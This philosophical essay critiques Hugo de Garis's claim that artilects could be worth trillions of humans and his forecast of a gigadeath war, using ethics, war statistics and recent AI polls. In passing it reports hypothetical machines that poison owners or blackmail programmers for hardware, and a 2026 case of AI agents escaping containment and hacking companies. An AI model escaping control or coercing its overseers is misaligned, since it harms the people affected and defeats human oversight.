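A Cosmist who says the stakes justify endangering humanity needs some idea of how high they are. In the first chapter of the 2001 draft, de Garis predicts that some people will put creating artilects ahead of human survival. He adds in brackets that to them one artilect is "worth" a trillion trillion human beings. That is 10²⁴ people, or 125 trillion for every person now alive.

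In the chapter on the war, de Garis imagines Cosmist leaders who would trade a billion lives for one artilect because they consider it equal to "trillions of trillions of trillions of humans". That is at least 10³⁶, a trillion times the earlier figure, and he doesn't explain the increase. Two chapters later he returns to a trillion trillion, now as the opinion of "diehard Cosmists".

De Garis always attributes these figures to other people. He says he is certainly not the kind of Cosmist who could calmly sacrifice a billion lives for one advanced artilect. But he never says the figures are too high, and he calls failing to build artilects a greater tragedy than a war that kills billions. Anyone who believes that must value artilects above billions of people, even if they have no exact number in mind.

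### From processing to worth

In the chapter on the Cosmists, de Garis calculates an artilect's speed, but he doesn't calculate its worth anywhere in the draft. An artilect made from an asteroid of about 10⁴⁰ atoms would process 10⁵⁵ bits a second, against 10¹⁶ for a human brain. Over a life of 80 years, or 2.5 billion seconds, a brain would process roughly 10²⁵ bits. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10²⁵, de Garis concludes that the artilect could process the equivalent of 10³⁰ human lives every second, which he notes is more than the number of atoms in a car.

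If worth were the same as processing, an artilect would be worth far more than a trillion trillion people, because it would exceed their combined lifetimes of processing within a millionth of a second. In one tick, the 10⁻¹⁵ seconds an atom takes to switch, it would do several hundred trillion lifetimes of processing, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. Someone who switched on an artilect for one tick and then destroyed it would therefore have done more good than all of human history, which even a Cosmist would probably not believe.

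Existing machines and animals also show that processing power and moral worth are different. De Garis wrote in 2008 that the top supercomputers were already close to the brain's processing rate but far from intelligent. Today's are more than a hundred times faster, and nobody thinks that shutting one down for repairs is like killing a hundred people. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but few people would save one elephant rather than two children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mention a human example. Much of the brain's cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people and matter just as much.

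De Garis does say that an artilect would be trillions of times more intelligent *if* intelligence goes with speed and memory. He never defends the further premise that worth goes with intelligence, or says how fast it rises. That premise affects the result more than any of his physics. His asteroid would process about 10³⁹ times as many bits a second as a brain, and different premises turn this into very different numbers:

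| How worth depends on processing speed | Worth of one artilect |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the speed | 10³⁹ people |
| In proportion to the square root of the speed | about 3 × 10¹⁹ people |
| In proportion to the number of zeros in the speed | about 3.4 people |
| Not at all, once a being counts as a person | 1 person |

The draft gives no reason to favour the first row over the third. The Cosmist has to explain what makes a being valuable and then show that artilects would have an enormous amount of it.

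### Utility monsters

The simplest explanation is that a being's worth depends on its welfare, meaning how well its life goes for it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to such a monster, because this would increase total happiness. Nozick thought this showed that utilitarianism was wrong. A Cosmist who relies on welfare instead accepts that humanity should be sacrificed for the artilect.

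Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives. Shulman and Bostrom try to make it easier by describing nine ways in which a digital mind might become a "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. One way is to run faster, because they argue that a life should be measured by the time the mind experiences, which could be a thousand years in one calendar year.

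This gives the Cosmist a better calculation than de Garis's. He expects artilects to think at least a million times faster than people and to live indefinitely. An artilect that lasted a billion years would therefore have 10¹⁵ years of experience, or about 12 trillion human lifetimes. If each of those years were as good as a good human year, and the years simply added up, one artilect's life could contain as much welfare as the lives of 12 trillion people. These assumptions are fairly modest, but to match a trillion trillion lives, every moment of the artilect's life would also have to be 80 billion times better than a good human moment.

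Machines might be able to feel more pleasure than people do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could perhaps build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torture. But that increase in intensity would be far less than a factor of 80 billion.

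It is also doubtful that the value of a life is just the sum of the value of its years. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart pointed out in the 1920s that if it were, an oyster-like creature with hardly any consciousness and a very slight surplus of pleasure would have a better life than any human, provided it lived long enough. McTaggart accepted this, but most people would rather have eighty human years than a billion years as a contented oyster.

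A Cosmist who did add up welfare might not build artilects at all. Some philosophers think a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences of the person living it. Shulman and Bostrom observe that engineers could make minds whose preferences were very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They also ask how welfare changes as minds get bigger. If a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build it, the best use of an asteroid is a few giant minds. If it grows more slowly, the best use is a vast number of tiny ones, and insects may already matter more in total than people. Nobody knows which is right. De Garis wants artilects because they would understand the universe, and tiny contented minds would not achieve that.

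Suppose artilects did turn out to be super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom say a simple utilitarian would then have people hand over all their resources, and let humanity perish if it was no longer useful. But they work out a compromise in which the new minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and people get 0.01 per cent. By the utilitarian's own measure, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the new minds everything. It might be over 90 per cent as good for people as keeping everything themselves, because digital minds would create so much wealth. So even a utilitarian who thinks artilects matter vastly more than people has almost nothing to gain from human extinction. Shulman and Bostrom admit that the hard part is making such an arrangement last, which the Terrans think nobody can do.

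### One mind or many?

The first of the nine routes is reproduction, since people can copy software quickly and cheaply. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this seems to confuse the value of a group with the value of its members. A trillion ordinary minds might together outweigh humanity without any one of them being a super-beneficiary.

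De Garis's calculation has the same ambiguity. He writes that an artilect could be "living the lives" of enormous numbers of people in a second. If he means that it would simulate 10³⁰ conscious people, then the asteroid's value would lie in the people it contained. The ordinary view that more people matter more would be enough to rank them above 8 billion others. But engineers could simulate happy people without building a godlike mind that might exterminate everyone else.

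It isn't clear that an asteroid-sized artilect would be one mind. A lump of rock with 10⁴⁰ atoms is several kilometres across, and light takes about 20 microseconds to cross it. In that time, each atom could switch 20 billion times. In a human brain, a signal can usually get across before a neuron has fired more than a few times. Compared with the brain, the artilect would be more like a civilization whose members communicate very slowly. If so, there may be no clear answer to what *one* artilect is worth.

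### Knowledge and achievement

De Garis seldom mentions how happy artilects would be. He admires what they would know and do, so his Cosmists might make a stronger case by appealing to perfectionism, the view that a good life develops a being's most important capacities. In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka argues that the human good consists in developing human nature, which includes the ability to form sophisticated beliefs and carry out sophisticated plans. On this view, knowledge and achievement are good even when they bring no pleasure.

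Artilects could do extremely well by this standard. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by Hurka and John Tasioulas in which the best achievements involve reaching a difficult goal through a plan divided into smaller and smaller plans. A machine that never got tired or distracted could pursue far more elaborate projects than any person. Hurka's theory concerns human nature, which an artilect would not have, but a Cosmist could say that reason is valuable in anything that has it.

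The Cosmist would still need to say how much excellence makes up for the loss of a life. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), Parfit tried to defend the idea that some goods are better than any amount of lesser ones. He wanted to explain why a huge number of drab lives couldn't make up for the loss of excellent ones. He had earlier illustrated the idea with a world that loses Mozart and is left with potatoes and Muzak, the bland background music of shops. A Cosmist could put artilects in Mozart's place and people in Muzak's. No number of people would then be worth as much as one artilect, so even valuing it at a trillion trillion people would be too low.

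But Parfit's examples of the best things come from human lives. To use his idea, the Cosmist would have to claim that friendship, science and even Mozart's music are like Muzak compared with what artilects would have. De Garis says things like this but doesn't argue for them.

People also don't normally think that excellence gives someone a stronger right to live. Beethoven wrote better music than his neighbours, which was a good reason to pay him and listen to him, but not a reason to think that killing two of them would have been less bad than killing him. The value of what someone produces is different from how much that person counts, and a Cosmist needs a claim about the latter to justify endangering people.

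### Higher moral status

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that the same amount of pain matters more in a person than in a mouse, because people have greater psychological capacities and therefore a higher moral status. By the same reasoning, the interests of a being with far greater capacities could count for more than a person's even if they were no stronger, which supports the Cosmist's comparison of people with mice. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient".

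Many philosophers reply that all persons have the same moral status. A Nobel laureate may be far more intelligent than someone who struggled at school, but it is equally wrong to kill either. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls compared this kind of equality to that of points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it even though some are nearer the centre. Allen Buchanan applies the idea to technologically enhanced people in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argues that a being is a person if it can understand reasons and be accountable to others for what it does, and that being better at this doesn't make it more of a person. On this view, an artilect with these capacities would have the same moral status as any one human person.

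One worry is that people have put themselves at the top of the moral scale because it suits them. Stones have no moral status, mice have some, and people have more, but it would be a lucky coincidence if the scale ended with the beings who devised it. Shulman and Bostrom find it a little suspicious when a theory makes minds of human size the best ones. Buchanan's view can't completely rule out a further threshold above personhood. But crossing it would presumably take a new kind of capacity, as different from reasoning as reasoning is from feeling pain, and not just faster processing. Nobody has managed to describe such a capacity.

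The existence of a higher being wouldn't make anyone else less important. Mice didn't begin to suffer less when people evolved. But people perform experiments on mice that they would never perform on one another, and artilects might treat people the same way.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar sees this as a reason not to create beings of higher status, which he calls "post-persons". Once they existed, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources, and everyone else would get what was left. By his argument, the Cosmist's premise counts against building artilects, because the more an artilect's interests would count, the greater the sacrifice people would have to make once it existed, and they owe it nothing before then.

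Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons may be possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong, for the reason in his title. He could be right if ordinary people lost some protection and got something valuable in return. But the Cosmists accept a risk of extermination, and nobody can compensate people who are dead. Whether the benefits could outweigh all those deaths is still in dispute, and the Cosmist who gives the figure just assumes they could.

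### Which side are you on?

In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant, so people don't need one to justify caring most about one another. He says that human beings matter to human beings, and that "it's a human being" is a good reason to help someone.

Williams imagines that benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive on Earth, study humanity, and conclude that the world would be better without it. He thinks the appropriate question would be "Which side are you on?" rather than whether the aliens were right by some impartial standard. He would expect people to resist, and he doesn't think they would first have to prove they were worth more than the aliens.

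This lets the Terrans admit that artilects would be cleverer, happier and more accomplished than people and still refuse to die for them, much as a mother wouldn't give up her child just because the neighbours' child is more talented.

However, Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments for loyalty to one's own kind to justify oppressing other people and abusing animals, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble racial supremacy. It would if it meant enslaving conscious machines or torturing them for fun. But the Terrans can put human survival first without denying that such machines would matter, and this is easier to defend when the machines don't exist yet.

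De Garis thinks of an artilect as a sort of child, and someone who feels that way may sincerely answer Williams's question by saying he is on the artilect's side. Williams might not have liked that answer, but he doesn't prove it mistaken. Still, if choosing artilects is a matter of loyalty, the Cosmist can no longer claim that the cosmos requires everyone else to choose them too.

### Forty-six heads in a row

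The figure of a trillion trillion has extreme consequences for anyone who takes it seriously. Suppose that a project would certainly kill all 8 billion people alive and had only a small chance of producing one artilect. The usual way to assess a gamble is by its expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. If an artilect is worth 10²⁴ people, the project has a positive expected value as long as its chance of success is greater than

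8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵,

or about 1 in 125 trillion. A plan that was as likely to work as a fair coin is to land heads 46 times in a row would be good enough. With the higher figure of 10³⁶, a chance of 1 in 10²⁶ would be more than enough.

Counting future generations raises the threshold, but not enough to be reassuring. If 8 billion people at a time would otherwise have lived on Earth for another billion years, for 80 years each, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. The Cosmists would then need a 1 in 10 million chance of success. By this calculation, they should go ahead even if they accepted that they would almost certainly fail and that everyone would die for nothing, so no evidence about how artilects were likely to behave could realistically change their minds.

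Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, the view that any certain good, however large, is worth giving up for a tiny chance of something good enough. Many think that any theory that implies it must be wrong. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger tells the mathematician Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers and will bring him an immense reward tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Someone who decides by expected value alone would therefore obey anyone who promised him enough.

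Others accept fanaticism because it is hard to reject. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99 per cent chance of saving vastly more. They would probably then accept another 1 per cent cut in the chance for another vast increase in the lives saved. Each trade looks sensible, but after about 3,200 of them the chance of saving anyone is 1 in 100 trillion. To deny that this tiny chance is better than the original certainty, a person has to refuse one of the trades, however many lives it would add, or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than it began with. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that the alternatives are worse than fanaticism.

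Some people would ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, which was about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. But any cut-off is arbitrary, and a large risk can be made up of many small ones. Value might instead have an upper limit, so that nothing could be worth a trillion trillion people. That has odd results too, because close to the limit it would hardly matter whether another billion people lived well or badly.

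Nobody has a fully satisfying solution. But even a fanatic has no clear reason to be a Cosmist, because building artilects could also do enormous harm. If a happy artilect could be as good as a trillion trillion happy people, an artilect in agony could presumably be as bad as a trillion trillion people in agony. A hasty project might also prevent a later, safer one from building something even better. To decide, the fanatic would have to know whether a good artilect was more likely than a terrible one, and by how much, when both chances might be around 1 in 100 trillion. Probabilities that small are impossible to estimate for a machine that nobody knows how to build.

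### "Too dumb to know"

De Garis himself gives the best reason to distrust the figure. He asks what artilects would produce in place of Beethoven's Ninth and answers that people are "too dumb to know". In the chapter about the lives of artilects, he suggests that they might explore space or create universes, but says these ideas are probably too human. He writes that dogs may think people look for bigger bones because people are bigger than dogs. He ends the chapter by admitting that humans cannot know what artilects would think about.

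If that is true, nobody can say that artilects' thoughts would be worth a trillion trillion human lives, or even one. A Cosmist who pictures artilects composing greater symphonies makes the same mistake as the dog by assuming that a superior mind would do the same things as his own, only better.

People can know that something is valuable without being able to appreciate it. Someone deaf from birth can reasonably believe that Beethoven's Ninth is great because many people who have heard it say so. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill similarly proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who had experienced both which they preferred. But nobody has lived as an artilect. Only artilects would be competent judges, and people can't consult them before deciding whether to build them. A Cyborg who had lived as both human and artilect might help, unless its human self had been swamped,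 as de Garis expects.

High intelligence doesn't guarantee worthwhile interests, either. Rawls imagined a man who could solve difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. An artilect might use all of its 10⁴⁰ atoms to do something equally pointless with great skill.

A determined Cosmist could answer that certainty isn't necessary, because even a one-in-a-million chance that an artilect would be worth 10²⁴ people gives it an expected worth of 10¹⁸ people. But this is Pascal's mugger again, except that the uncertainty is now about how much success would be worth, not whether the project will succeed. The same response applies, since there may also be a one-in-a-million chance that artilects would be horrifying in ways people are too limited to foresee.

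People would particularly need to know whether artilects would be conscious. De Garis takes seriously the physicist Roger Penrose's view that consciousness needs more than computation, and replies that, if so, engineers could copy whatever nature does. This is a reasonable argument that people could one day build *some* conscious machine. It doesn't show that an artilect would be one, especially after it had redesigned itself many times. If artilects improved by evolution, as de Garis expects, and being conscious made them slower, evolution might remove consciousness.

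Scientists disagree about what would make a machine conscious. Many think that any system organized in the right way would be conscious, whatever its material. But according to neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however intelligently it behaved. Shulman and Bostrom, who assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, note that many of the theories precise enough to apply to computers seem to imply that even extremely simple programs are conscious.

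Some philosophers think that a machine with goals of its own could matter morally even if it felt nothing. But it is hard to believe that it would matter more than one person who can feel, let alone a trillion trillion of them. A Cosmist who was wrong about consciousness might create a machine that solved every problem in physics without finding any of them interesting. If it then exterminated humanity, it would not enjoy its existence afterward.

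## Would the dispute lead to a war that kills billions?

In his February 2001 essay, de Garis writes that he sees "no way out of a gigadeath artilect war". In his draft from the same year, he is more cautious about how the war would come about. He calls his story a sample scenario, admits that he is speculating, and invites readers to invent a better one, though he expects many of their versions to end with billions of deaths too. He predicts both that the dispute over artilects will become a major war and that a major war late this century will kill billions. He argues for these predictions separately, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

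### From a poisoned drink to an asteroid

In the draft, the dispute is mostly talk for decades, with some sabotage and a few murders. Most people tolerate their increasingly clever robots as long as the robots hurt nobody. Then something goes wrong, though de Garis can't say what. He suggests that a household robot might poison its owners' drinks, soldier robots might run out of control, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers into giving it better hardware. After enough such incidents, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a level of intelligence it considers safe.

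Some countries refuse. In de Garis's example, Japan depends on selling robots and can't afford to stop while Korea or China carries on. Terran countries might impose an embargo on those that refuse. They also spy on Cosmists at home, because molecular engineering might let one person build an artilect in a basement. After further accidents, the remaining countries change their minds, until probably every government on Earth is Terran.

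The Cosmists then form a secret society and send a few hundred people to an asteroid. They pose as miners, perhaps belonging to a religious order, which would explain why they never come home. De Garis prefers an asteroid to hiding on Earth because missiles would take so long to reach it that the colonists could escape to other asteroids. Besides artilects, the colony develops weapons, such as microscopic machines that destroy human brains, or others that copy themselves and eat all the plants. When the Terrans discover what the colonists are doing and threaten to destroy them, the Cosmists reveal their weapon, and the two sides face each other as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. If war breaks out, billions of people on Earth die.

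In the 2008 paper, de Garis leaves out the asteroid, and the war begins when the Terrans seize a world government and start purging the Cosmists. In the draft, a tiny hidden group faces every government on Earth, but in the paper the Cosmists have their own military and are numerous enough for a purge to kill millions of them. De Garis doesn't explain how they raised a military under a world government, or why the Terrans would need a coup if most people already agreed with them.

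### What he argues for and what he assumes

De Garis gives reasons for some of the steps in the draft and simply asserts others:

| Step | What de Garis offers in support |
|---|---|
| Clever machines alarm people | Evolution made people pay close attention to fear |
| A machine causes a serious accident | Nobody can fully test something so complex |
| Every country accepts a ban | Little beyond further accidents, and he gives a good reason why countries would refuse |
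| Cosmists hide a colony in space | A plan, with the atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos as a precedent for secrecy |
| The colony's weapons can devastate Earth | The brilliance of the colonists |
| Neither side backs down | The strength of their hatred |
| Billions die | A graph of earlier wars |

The first two steps look sound. The AI agents that escaped containment at OpenAI in summer 2026 and hacked other companies were quite like the accidents de Garis imagined. But no worldwide ban followed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and that President Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. That resembles the point in de Garis's story where Japan refuses the ban. He needs every government to become Terran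 eventually, because if some held out, the war would be between countries rather than between Terrans and Cosmists.

A long chain of steps is also less likely than any single step in it. If each of the seven had an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all seven would be 21 per cent. De Garis could reply that many other routes lead to the same war, just as someone can predict that a drunk driver will crash without knowing at which corner. That is a fair reply about the asteroid. But every route to gigadeath needs two well-armed sides that refuse to back down, and he mostly assumes those steps.

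De Garis writes that when people hate each other enough to kill and both sides have the latest weapons, the conflict will probably be major. But the Cold War superpowers had such weapons and plenty of hostility, and they never fought the nuclear war that many people expected, although they backed opposite sides in wars that killed millions.

A better argument for de Garis's pessimism than the one he gives is that deterrence might fail. It worked in the Cold War partly because each superpower preferred living with the other to a nuclear war. A Terran convinced that artilects would exterminate everybody might see nothing to lose by attacking. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could usually agree on a settlement that would spare both sides the losses. He argued that sometimes each side hides its strength or intentions,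 and sometimes neither can trust the other to keep a bargain after the balance of power has shifted. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, but thought these were rarer.

De Garis's scenario has all of these problems. The colony is secret, the Cosmists would be unbeatable as soon as they had an artilect, and they wouldn't settle for a machine that was less than godlike. If two armed camps formed over artilects, they would therefore find it unusually hard to make peace, but it is much less clear that the camps would form.

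People can believe their opponents are responsible for mass killing without going to war with them. Many opponents of abortion in the United States think it has killed tens of millions of innocent people. Since the 1970s, extremists have murdered at least eleven people in attacks on clinics and their staff, but nearly everyone else who shares the belief has relied on votes, courts and protest. But the American dispute over slavery led to a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The fighting began after seven states had left the Union and formed a government that was raising its own army. Strong moral feelings seem to be far more dangerous when each side controls territory and troops. De Garis's Cosmists would have to acquire both in secret.

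### The graph behind "gigadeath"

In the 2008 paper, de Garis graphs deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50 to 100 million for the Second, and "billions" for the artilect war. He doesn't say how he extended the line. The simplest way to reach billions is to assume that the death toll keeps growing by the same percentage every year.

Between 1815 and 1945, a period of 130 years, his figures grow by a factor of 50 to 100, or between 3 and 4 per cent a year. Another 145 years of growth at the same rate, up to 2090, gives

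50 million × 50^(145/130) ≈ 4 billion

for the lower figure and

100 million × 100^(145/130) ≈ 17 billion

for the higher one. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at a little over 10 billion in the 2080s, so the higher estimate would kill more people than there will be.

Small changes in method also change the answer enormously. De Garis's figure for the Napoleonic Wars is low. Historians usually estimate several million deaths, so the second row below uses 4 million.

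| How the line is extended to 2090 | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Constant percentage growth since 1815 | 4 to 17 billion |
| The same, with 4 million Napoleonic deaths | 0.8 to 3.6 billion |
| Constant percentage growth since 1918 | 7 to 570 billion |
| A straight line since 1815 | 100 to 210 million |

A method that can give 100 million or 570 billion from nearly the same data is not much use for forecasting. In the 2001 essay, de Garis extends a different graph, which starts from about 200 million political deaths in the twentieth century. That total includes purges and genocides as well as many separate wars, so it can't show how many people one war would kill.

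The choice of wars is also a problem. Between the Napoleonic Wars and 1914, the graph leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China that ended in 1864 and killed perhaps 20 million people, about as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. It also leaves out every war since 1945. If death tolls had kept growing at his rate, a major war in 2026 would kill between about 600 million and 1.8 billion people, but the deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million each. A graph limited to enormous wars can't show that wars are becoming enormous, so it wouldn't help de Garis to say that the wars since 1945 were not major ones.

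### Do the biggest wars keep getting bigger?

A more basic problem with extending a line through record wars is that records rise even when nothing else changes. Someone who measures the height of every passer-by will keep finding a new tallest person for a while, even though people aren't getting taller. Height records soon level off, but war records can keep rising steeply because a few wars are vastly larger than the rest.

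The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that the sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the number of wars falls only slowly as their size increases. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. He found that a power law fits well for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. He estimated that the probability of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x*^−1.53. Wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, and waiting twice as long would typically make the largest war on record nearly four times as large. Three record wars, each larger than the last, are thus what one might expect even if the pattern of wars never changed.

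In Clauset's example, if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking along a line of them would see thousands of tiny people and might conclude that giants had died out.

People may be making the same mistake about wars when they conclude, as many have, that the world has become more peaceful because there have been few large wars since 1945. Clauset counted 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths between 1823 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many histories in which the risk of war never changed, and 62 per cent of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend, according to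 University of Colorado Boulder (2018). But Clauset's data can't rule out a modest real improvement either. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård, in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020), found signs of a shift towards smaller wars, most likely from about 1950.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, looked much further back, at 565 conflicts since the first century, and included civilian deaths. They found no trend in the number of large wars over the last 500 years. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were on average 93 years apart, so a few decades without one are weak evidence that such wars have become rarer. Their list also shows how much the trend depends on starting the graph with Napoleon. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, in the third century, killed about 38 million people, or 19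 per cent of everyone then alive. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent. The ancient figures are very unreliable, but any trend that disappears when they are included is also unreliable.

None of this rules out a war that kills billions. Cirillo and Taleb argue that the average of past wars makes war look less deadly than it is, because the worst possible wars haven't happened yet. They point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have harmed anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the means to kill everybody. The only firm upper limit they accept is the world's population. Cirillo also warns against "naive extrapolations" in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, and a line through three wars is a good example.

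The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached similar conclusions in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-term decline in how often wars start or how deadly they are. He calculated that if there are 50 wars in the next century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one of them will kill more than 1 per cent of the world's population in battle, or at least 70 million people. He explains in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) that huge wars can have ordinary causes. Leaders who don't want to lose make one reasonable-looking decision after another, and a small war becomes a catastrophe that nobody intended.

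According to Nautilus, Clauset's model gives a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a plausible range from under 400 years to about 11,000. If the risk is constant, that median implies a chance of about 4 per cent by 2100. Clauset says such figures should not be used as predictions, since they assume that a pattern found in much smaller wars continues far beyond them. The chance of a billion deaths in total would be higher, because the model leaves out civilians. Clare (2022) describes an estimate, based on Braumoeller's figures, that puts the chance of a war that kills everyone this century at just under 1 per cent. These rough figures are high enough to worry about, but they fall far short of de Garis's confidence that a major war will mean gigadeath.

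### Weapons, with or without artilects

De Garis would have done better to discuss weapons instead of the graph. Nuclear weapons may already be able to kill billions of people. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even a disputed model of how people would die is better evidence than a line on a graph. Engineered diseases could add to the danger.

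De Garis expects *any* major war late in the century to cause gigadeath, so the billions of deaths in his forecast come from the weapons, and the dispute over artilects is only one possible cause of such a war. A war over Taiwan, or one started by a misread radar signal, could kill just as many people. If he is right about the weapons, banning artilects would not remove the danger, and humanity would need to control the weapons whichever side won the argument.

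This also makes it hard to blame the war on building artilects, because the war would come from fighting over the decision, whichever way it goes. The Cosmists might start it because somebody was stopping them from building an artilect, just as the Terrans might start it because somebody was building one.

### Are people dividing into camps?

De Garis expected debate over artilects to split people into bitterly opposed parties before the violence began. So far, public opinion has been fairly one-sided. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent said "too slow". About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

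The poll closest to de Garis's question is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. It described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such systems would fall far short of an artilect but would still raise the issue of species dominance. Thirty per cent of respondents said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that a further 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Sixteen per cent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

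The wording may have influenced the answers. Before answering, people read that proponents expect "enormous benefits" while critics warn of "extreme risks", and they rated lists of both. The Future of Life Institute, which published the results, campaigns against superintelligence and has exaggerated what they show. The institute reported that its president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 5 per cent chose "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark seems to have subtracted that figure from 100. That counts people who were unsure or content with normal business development as opponents of the race.

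Other polls suggest that people are cautious about AI without being Terrans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Readers of the science website Live Science were more hostile. Of the 1,787 who answered a question in *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* about letting AI surpass human intelligence, 46 per cent wanted to stop AI development now, 30 per cent wanted to delay it, and 9 per cent thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Both these readers and de Garis's audiences, roughly half of whom voted for artilects, chose to take part, so neither group represents the public. But the difference between them suggests that an interest in science doesn't reliably make people Cosmists.

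Bryson Gillette's survey also bears on de Garis's prediction that people who knew more science would lean towards Cosmism. People who did best on a test about what AI can already do were more worried. Seventy-nine per cent of them considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, against 48 per cent of those who did worst. Yet 52 per cent of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. They may not be committed to it, though, since even more of them supported heavily regulated development, and some must have supported both.

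Americans have not divided by party either. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI is "not a polarized issue", and Ortutay and Sanders report that few people think either main party would handle it better. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by people who agree about little else, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories included Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, and Mike Mullen, the top American military officer under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it in a newsletter.

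The statement is much milder than the position of de Garis's Terrans, because its signatories would lift the ban if scientists and the public were satisfied, while a Terran would never allow an artilect to exist. Nobody has polled the full Cosmist position, which accepts a risk of human extinction for the sake of greater beings. Its supporters are probably a small part of the 16 per cent, since many people who want faster AI hope for new medicines and economic growth. In the draft, de Garis thought that most people would side with the Terrans "when push really comes to shove". If so, a civil war would pit a huge majority against a few enthusiasts, and would more likely end in arrests than in billions of deaths.

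AI leaders have begun to accuse one another of something like Cosmism. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Even the view Axios reported is not Cosmism in de Garis's sense, because someone can want AI to make decisions for people's benefit. De Garis expected industrialists with powerful egos to lead the Cosmists, but so far these executives have publicly presented themselves as defenders of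 humanity.

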